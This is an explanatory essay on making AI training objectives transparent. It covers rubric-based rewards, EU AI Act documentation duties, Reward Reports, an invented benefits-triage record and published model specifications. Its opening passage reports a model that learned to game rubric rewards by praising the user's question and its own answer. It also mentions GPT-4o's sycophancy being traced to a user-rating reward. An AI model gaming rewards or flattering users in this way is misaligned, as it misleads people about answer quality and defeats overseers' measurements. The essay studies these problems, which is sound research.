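Developers also use rubrics as rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way and improved its HealthBench results by up to about 30% over training with a judge that simply gave each answer an overall mark. They also compared two ways of using the rubric, either adding up the criteria with fixed weights or showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score. The second method generally worked better, but it leaves a model to decide how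 to balance the criteria, and nobody can see the weights it applied.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Zenan Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with more than 10,000 rubrics. The model learned to game them by praising the user's question at the start of its answers and adding praise for its own answer. The researchers added a rubric that penalises this behaviour, and vetoes that cancel an answer's other points if it fails a critical criterion. A veto of this kind would fix the chest pain example. They also found that training on strict instructions and creative writing together could make the model worse at one as it improved at the other, so they trained in stages.

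Longer rubrics may not solve the problem, because optimisation can still exploit whatever they omit. Junkai Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the most important errors occur among the highest-scoring answers, where a rubric often fails to separate excellent answers from good ones. They refine the criteria by comparing strong answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds new criteria during training by comparing the current model's answers with those of a reference model, and reports gains of up to 8% over a fixed rubric. This method resembles the regular revision of the proxy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, except that a language model proposes most of the revisions.

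*RubricHub* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench after training with a large collection of automatically generated rubrics, ahead of OpenAI's far larger GPT-5. The small model may have learned to give better medical advice, or just to write the kind of answer that scores well on rubrics. A higher score on another rubric would not show which. Doctors could tell by comparing the two models' answers without seeing any criteria, especially if they could raise problems that no rubric had listed.

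## How can an objective show in what way it serves its goal?

Doctors can compare two models' answers and judge which model gives better advice, but they cannot tell from the comparison which parts of good care the objective rewarded. Two objectives can serve the same goal in different ways and fail under different conditions. Suppose a city wants to pay hardship benefits quickly to people who are about to lose their homes. One objective identifies them by rent arrears and another by court notices. Both pick out nearly the same people today, so they are equally faithful to the goal. If a new law makes landlords try mediation before they go to court, the notices will come later and the second objective will miss people who need help. To predict this failure, an official would need to know that the second objective relies on court notices, not just that both objectives had passed the same test.

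An objective needs to be transparent to outsiders as well as faithful to its goal. Shen and colleagues argue that engineers should document an objective's design well enough for people to judge how far to trust it.

### Why explaining decisions is not enough

Most explanations people receive from AI systems concern a single decision. For example, the city might tell a claimant that her claim went into the slow queue because she has no rent arrears, and that two months of arrears would have put it in the fast queue. This may be accurate, and it helps her if the records are wrong. But it doesn't show that the objective counts only evictions from a rented home, so it never counts someone sleeping on a friend's sofa as at risk. More explanations of this kind would not reveal the gap, because each one lists factors the model used.

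Explaining the whole model is more informative but has a similar limit. A complete list of the weights in the health-cost software would have shown how it predicted spending, but not whether spending was the right thing to predict. Shen and colleagues note that some situations call for a justification, meaning the reasons a decision is right under laws and norms, rather than a description of the features behind it. An account of an objective is a justification of this kind, and it covers every decision the system makes.

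### What law and procurement rules require

*Annex IV* of the EU's AI Act lists what the technical documentation for a high-risk system must contain. The provider must describe the system's intended purpose, how the training data was labelled, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". It must also explain why the system's performance metrics are appropriate. A careful reader could combine these entries to reconstruct much of how the provider got from the goal to the objective.

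However, a provider could truthfully write that its system minimises log-loss, which by itself reveals almost nothing about the goal. The provider has to justify the metrics but not the label, and does not have to state which parts of the intended purpose the objective omits. The annex mentions trade-offs, but only those in the technical solutions a provider adopts to comply with the Act, so the provider need not report how much a missed claim counts relative to a needless fast-track decision.

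Annex XI similarly requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to describe what the model is designed to optimise for, along with the main design choices and the reasons for them. For a model trained on several rewards, a useful description would list the rewards and their weights, but the annex does not explicitly require this.

The two annexes apply at different times. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 for models they released before that date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

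The public has no general right to read these files. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the documentation for high-risk systems is mainly meant to demonstrate compliance and inform national authorities and the organisations that use the system. A tenants' charity that suspected a gap in the city's objective would have to persuade an authority to look at the files.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more disclosure. Under the version that Shen and colleagues examined, amended up to 2023, departments must publish a plain-language description of how a system's components work and information on how well the system meets the programme's aims. They must also give people a meaningful explanation when they refuse them a benefit. The government revised the directive again in June 2025 and kept this general approach. A department could comply by reporting that it now decides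 90% of claims on time. Readers would learn something about results but not which recorded outcome the model predicts.

The World Economic Forum's guidelines suggest that public buyers ask suppliers what data they used, whether the model learned by reinforcement learning or some other method, and what biases they know of. A supplier could answer the question about method with "reinforcement learning" without describing the reward. The guidelines also suggest keeping a log of the development process and allowing independent audits.

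| Text | Most useful information about the objective | Who can read it | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | What the system optimises for, and how people labelled the data | Mainly authorities | Parts of the purpose that the label omits |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | What the model optimises for, and the reasons for design choices | Authorities, on request | The weights of different rewards |
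| Canada's directive | How components work, and results against the programme's aims | The public | The label, the loss and the threshold |
| World Economic Forum guidelines | The buyer's statement of the problem, and the type of learning | The buyer, and auditors if the contract allows them | The objective itself |

Public buyers could close most of these gaps with one contract clause. They already write the problem statement, so they could require the supplier to either name the part of the objective that serves each line of the statement or list that line as an omission.

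### Documents about the objective itself

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document about a system's objective. A Reward Report has six sections, covering the system's basic details, the intent behind the optimisation, the institutions and people affected, and the system's implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Designers explain the formula in ordinary language and list the metrics in the reward, with their reasons for choosing them. They also list metrics that matter for oversight but were left out of the reward, such as differences between demographic groups, and explain why.

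The implementation section covers the weights, which most other documents omit. If the designers combined several terms into one objective, they must explain how they scaled them. They must also describe known cases of reward hacking in the field and how the system avoids them. A changelog records every later revision and what prompted it.

Despite the name, the form is meant for more than reinforcement learning. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues argue that any model that developers deploy and retrain on new data behaves like a learning agent, because its outputs shape the data it learns from next. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) also calls this a useful way to think about systems that do not formally use rewards.

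*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper by members of the same team, compares the Reward Report with two older forms, the datasheet, which describes a dataset, and the model card, which describes a trained model. Neither covers the choice of what to optimise. Designers would complete part of a Reward Report before training, including the features and rewards they considered and rejected. This helps outsiders, who can challenge a reason for preferring court notices to arrears more easily than a bare statement that the system uses court notices.

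The reports are intended for regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups. The policy paper also predicts that courts will use them in negligence cases, which depend largely on whether a company could have foreseen the harm. A company that had recorded a risk in its own report would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. But this also gives lawyers a reason to keep reports vague, so a purely voluntary scheme would probably produce the least detail where the risks are greatest.

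Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues wrote example reports for a game-playing system, a film recommender, a traffic simulation and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. For the chatbot, they worked with its designers and combined existing documents. Writing that report raised questions that the model cards had not settled, such as who could veto the chatbot's public operation and what outputs would lead Meta to take it offline. The examples show that people can fill in the form for very different systems, but not that a regulator who reads a report is more likely to find a fault.

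Banks and investment firms already have a review process that could be extended to objectives. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes that firms review, approve and version-control a reward function as they would any other risk document. For a system that blocks fraudulent payments, the review should cover the cost assigned to each kind of mistake. The ratio of these costs determines when to refuse a payment, just as it determined when a car should brake for a possible pedestrian. Suppose a fraud costs $200 and the bank puts the harm of a wrong refusal at $5. The bank will then refuse any payment with more than a 2.4% chance of being fraudulent. If the real harm to customers is $50, the threshold should be 20%.

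Aldridge and Krawciw say that firms measure fraud losses carefully but rarely price wrongful refusals with the same care. They want someone outside the team responsible for the model's accuracy to approve both costs before deployment and at every retraining. They also want firms to check whether wrongful refusals fall more heavily on protected groups, because a model can reduce fraud losses by refusing a larger number of honest people in certain districts.

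The proposal is untested, but there is some evidence that it is needed. Aldridge and Krawciw examined the regulatory filings of 100 of the largest American money managers. They found that 75 disclosed some use of AI, and only 24 of those also disclosed a formal policy for governing it.

### A record for a benefits system

The same idea works on a single page. Suppose the city uses a model to sort hardship claims into a fast queue, where staff decide within three days, and an ordinary queue, where they take 30. Its record (all details invented) might read as follows:

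| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Decide urgent claims before people lose their home, heating or food. The council adopted this wording in March. |
| Construct | Urgency: the risk of serious hardship within 30 days if the claim waits. |
| Proxy | A court notice of eviction or an energy disconnection within 30 days. The data cover only past claims that waited in the ordinary queue. |
| Objective | Log-loss on that outcome. Claims with a predicted risk above 5% go into the fast queue, which treats one missed urgent claim as being as bad as 19 needless fast decisions. |
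| Omissions | Hunger. People without a tenancy or energy account in their own name. Whether a fast decision would actually prevent the hardship. |
| Rejected alternative | The number of phone calls a claimant makes, because people who speak little of the local language call less often. |
| Evidence | Caseworkers ranked 200 pairs of claims by urgency. The model agreed in 172 pairs, but in only 27 of the 50 that involved somebody without a tenancy. No trial has measured hardship. |
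| Person answerable | The director of benefits, who must approve any change to the label, the data or the threshold. |

The tenants' charity can now act on its suspicion. It can read that the proxy excludes people without a tenancy, and see from the evidence that the model does hardly better than chance on pairs that involve them. It could not have learned this from the overall agreement rate of 86%. The charity can ask the city to send these people's claims straight to a caseworker, which requires no change to the model.

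The record is also useful inside the city. Suppose the fast queue fills up and an engineer wants to raise the threshold to 10%. A missed urgent claim would then count as much as nine needless fast decisions instead of 19. The director has to decide whether the council would accept that, and might ask for more caseworkers instead. Without the entry on the objective, nobody outside the engineering team would know that this decision had to be made.

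The record also shows that the model learned only from claims that waited, much as a child welfare model can learn only from families whom workers screened out. Caseworkers probably sent the most obviously urgent claims to the fast queue, so its training data may include few examples of the people the model most needs to recognise.

### Published behaviour specifications

The most detailed public statements of what AI systems are for come from the companies that make language models. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. *Living constitutions* (2026) traces how the constitution has grown from fewer than 350 words in Anthropic's original 2022 research to a long document with a hierarchy of values.

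These documents contain many reasons, which lists of metrics usually lack, but detailed reasons do not always make behaviour easier to predict. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules with judgement that the model applies to each situation. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but it generally prefers judgement because rules cannot anticipate every case. A reader therefore learns a good deal about Anthropic's aims but cannot always work out what the model should do.

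A specification is also closer to a goal than to an objective. Companies use these texts in training, but the published versions do not explain how the text becomes a reward or how much weight that reward has relative to others. For example, OpenAI's specification already discouraged flattery in 2025, but it did not disclose the reward based on users' ratings that OpenAI later partly blamed for GPT-4o's sycophancy.

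Researchers can at least test whether models follow the texts. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had a language model write 20 test prompts for each. They first had a copy of each company's model judge whether the model followed its own company's document. Anthropic's scored 81.6%, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The researchers deliberately included prompts likely to cause trouble, so these scores don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. In addition, Google's document was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022.

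OpenAI's document told the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked down models that explained how to perform CPR on someone whose heart had stopped, because the explanation broke the rule as written, even though it could save a life. Outsiders were able to find this flaw because OpenAI had published the document. Ahmed and colleagues warn that if developers base rewards on such statements, a badly worded sentence becomes a badly designed objective.

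Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, later tested models against the OpenAI and Anthropic documents. They separated firm rules, which use words such as "must", from softer guidance, and tested each rule in four ways, from a direct request to a prompt that pressed the model to break it. GPT-4o violated OpenAI's firm rules in 36% of tests, while two Claude models violated Anthropic's firm rules in 0% and 3% of tests.

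The comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, because its document was easier to follow. Models from companies with no connection to either document also scored higher on Anthropic's, and the Claude models broke about 19% of OpenAI's firm rules. GPT-4o also predated the tested version of the specification by 16 months. On a matched set of tests, the newer GPT-5.5 broke 32% of the firm rules and GPT-4o broke 42%. After allowing for difficulty, Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign that any model favoured its own company's document.

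Their scores depend partly on which model acts as judge. Switching among three judge models could change a single model's overall score by as much as 22 percentage points, although the order of the models hardly changed. The software that extracted rules also tended to drop qualifications, which makes violations look more common. A buyer can therefore put more trust in the ranking than in any single percentage.

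Rhodes and Singer also checked how many obligations in each kind of document an AI system could itself obey or break in a single response. This was true of about 68% of the obligations in the company specifications, compared with 32% in laws on AI transparency and 25% in rules on financial conduct. One expert checked a sample of 60 classifications and agreed with most of them. The difference makes sense because laws mostly impose duties on firms. Someone still has to translate a duty to design a transparent system into a rule about what the system does, and at present the company usually does this.

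### Making a learned reward readable

Documents work well when people wrote the objective by hand, but the makers of a reward model may not know what it has learned to reward. One remedy is to build it from parts with names. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a model to score each answer on 19 attributes, including correctness, safety and length. A second, small network reads the user's prompt x and chooses the weights:

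reward = Σ gᵢ(x) × (rᵢ − λᵢ × r_length)

Here rᵢ is the score on attribute i, and gᵢ(x) is its weight for prompt x. The researchers set each λᵢ so that the corrected score no longer rises with length across a reference set of answers. This directly corrects a well-known shortcut, and it is possible only because length has its own score.

A reader can use the separate scores and their weights to see why one answer beats another. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for safety, while answer B scores 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for safety, A wins by 0.82 to 0.74. With equal weights, B wins by 0.80 to 0.70. If the first pair of weights were used for a medical question, a hospital could object to the low weight on safety.

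On a standard benchmark for reward models, this 8-billion-parameter model did better than GPT-4 used as a judge and came close to a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Splitting the reward did not make the model much less accurate, at least by the standards of 2024. But the score labelled "safety" does not necessarily measure safety. It predicts what raters called safe, and the model may have learned shortcuts for predicting it.

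Another approach works backwards from the judgements to describe in words what they reward. For *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Arduin Findeis, Timo Kaufmann and colleagues had a language model suggest principles that might explain why people preferred one answer to another. They merged similar principles, tested each on the data, and kept those that predicted the choices best. To check the list, they gave only the list to another language model and asked it to reproduce the original preferences. The method recovered known principles from artificial data and worked on real judgements, including those of individual users. But different lists can explain the same choices, much as different rewards can explain the same drives.

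In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Rajiv Movva, Smitha Milli and colleagues used a network to break the difference between two answers into separate features. A language model then described each feature, so the researchers did not have to suggest principles in advance. Across seven datasets, a few readable features accounted for most of what an ordinary reward model could predict. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while paid annotators in other datasets did not. Users of a public site for comparing chatbots tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. The researchers used this finding to correct the data. Reversing the labels on such examples improved the resulting model's safety by 37% without a loss in general performance.

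Shen and colleagues also asked for a way to identify where two rewards would lead to different behaviour, in terms people can understand. Junqi Jiang and colleagues (2024) offer a partial answer for language models in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. They rewrite an answer to change one quality, such as its clarity or harmfulness, and check whether the reward model's preference changes. Doing this for two reward models shows which qualities affect each one's preferences and produces examples on which the two differ.

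Engineers can compare two rewards by training an agent on each and looking for situations in which the agents would act differently. Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir (2022), in *"I Don't Think So"*, showed people short clips of such disagreements. Viewers identified the better agent more reliably than when they saw highlights of each agent separately. The method compares trained behaviour, so a difference may come from a flaw in training rather than from the rewards.

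People may also fail to understand an objective even when they can see its parts. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Andrew Anderson and colleagues tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing each type of reward the agent expected, some saw a map of what it was attending to, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Anyone who publishes the parts of a reward should therefore test whether readers can use them.

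### Gaming, empty documents and disputed goals

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure can help people game a system and may expose private data. If claimants knew that a single late energy bill put them in the fast queue, some would stop paying. The risk of gaming depends on what the city publishes, however. Knowing that the model ignores hunger, or that the director answers for the threshold, would do little to help claimants game the system. The city could publish everything in the record except the list of input features and their weights, and give that list only to auditors.

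Keeping a weak proxy secret also puts people who apply alone at a disadvantage, because professional advisers see many claims and can work out what succeeds. If claimants can easily raise their scores without being in greater need, a proxy that is harder to fake, such as a notice issued by the court, is usually a better remedy than secrecy. Fraud detection is harder because offenders look for the threshold and there may be no good substitute for the proxy, so the case for confidential review by an outside body is strong there.

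A document can also be accurate but useless. "The model minimises log-loss to support timely decisions" is true of the city's system, but the charity would learn nothing from it. Longer forms do not solve this, since a supplier can fill 50 pages with similar sentences. The city could test whether a record informs its readers by giving them 20 pairs of past claims and asking which claim in each pair the system ranked as more urgent. Readers who have learned nothing will get about 10 right. If people with the record get 17 and people with the supplier's brochure get 11, the record is informative. The pairs should include cases that fall under the omissions, because a general impression of the system is most likely to mislead readers there.

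A record can also become false. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that nothing in a running system enforces a policy document when the system changes. The city could reduce this risk by storing the record with the code and requiring the director to approve both before each release. This would cover changes to the label and the threshold, which engineers make deliberately. The city would still have to repeat its tests to detect changes in how claimants or landlords behave.

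The hardest objection is that the goal may be unclear or in dispute. Politicians often agree on a phrase such as "urgent hardship" because it leaves open whether families with children should come before people facing eviction. Writing down a ratio of 19 to 1 could break up that agreement or make a contested choice look more precise than it is. These are real drawbacks, but the system will apply some ratio whether or not anyone records it, and an engineer will choose that ratio if councillors don't.

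When people disagree about what the goal means, the city can record which interpretation it chose, who chose it, and who objected. It can also build one objective for each interpretation and run both on last year's claims. If 930 of 1,000 claims would go into the same queue either way, the councillors can debate the other 70 with the files in front of them.
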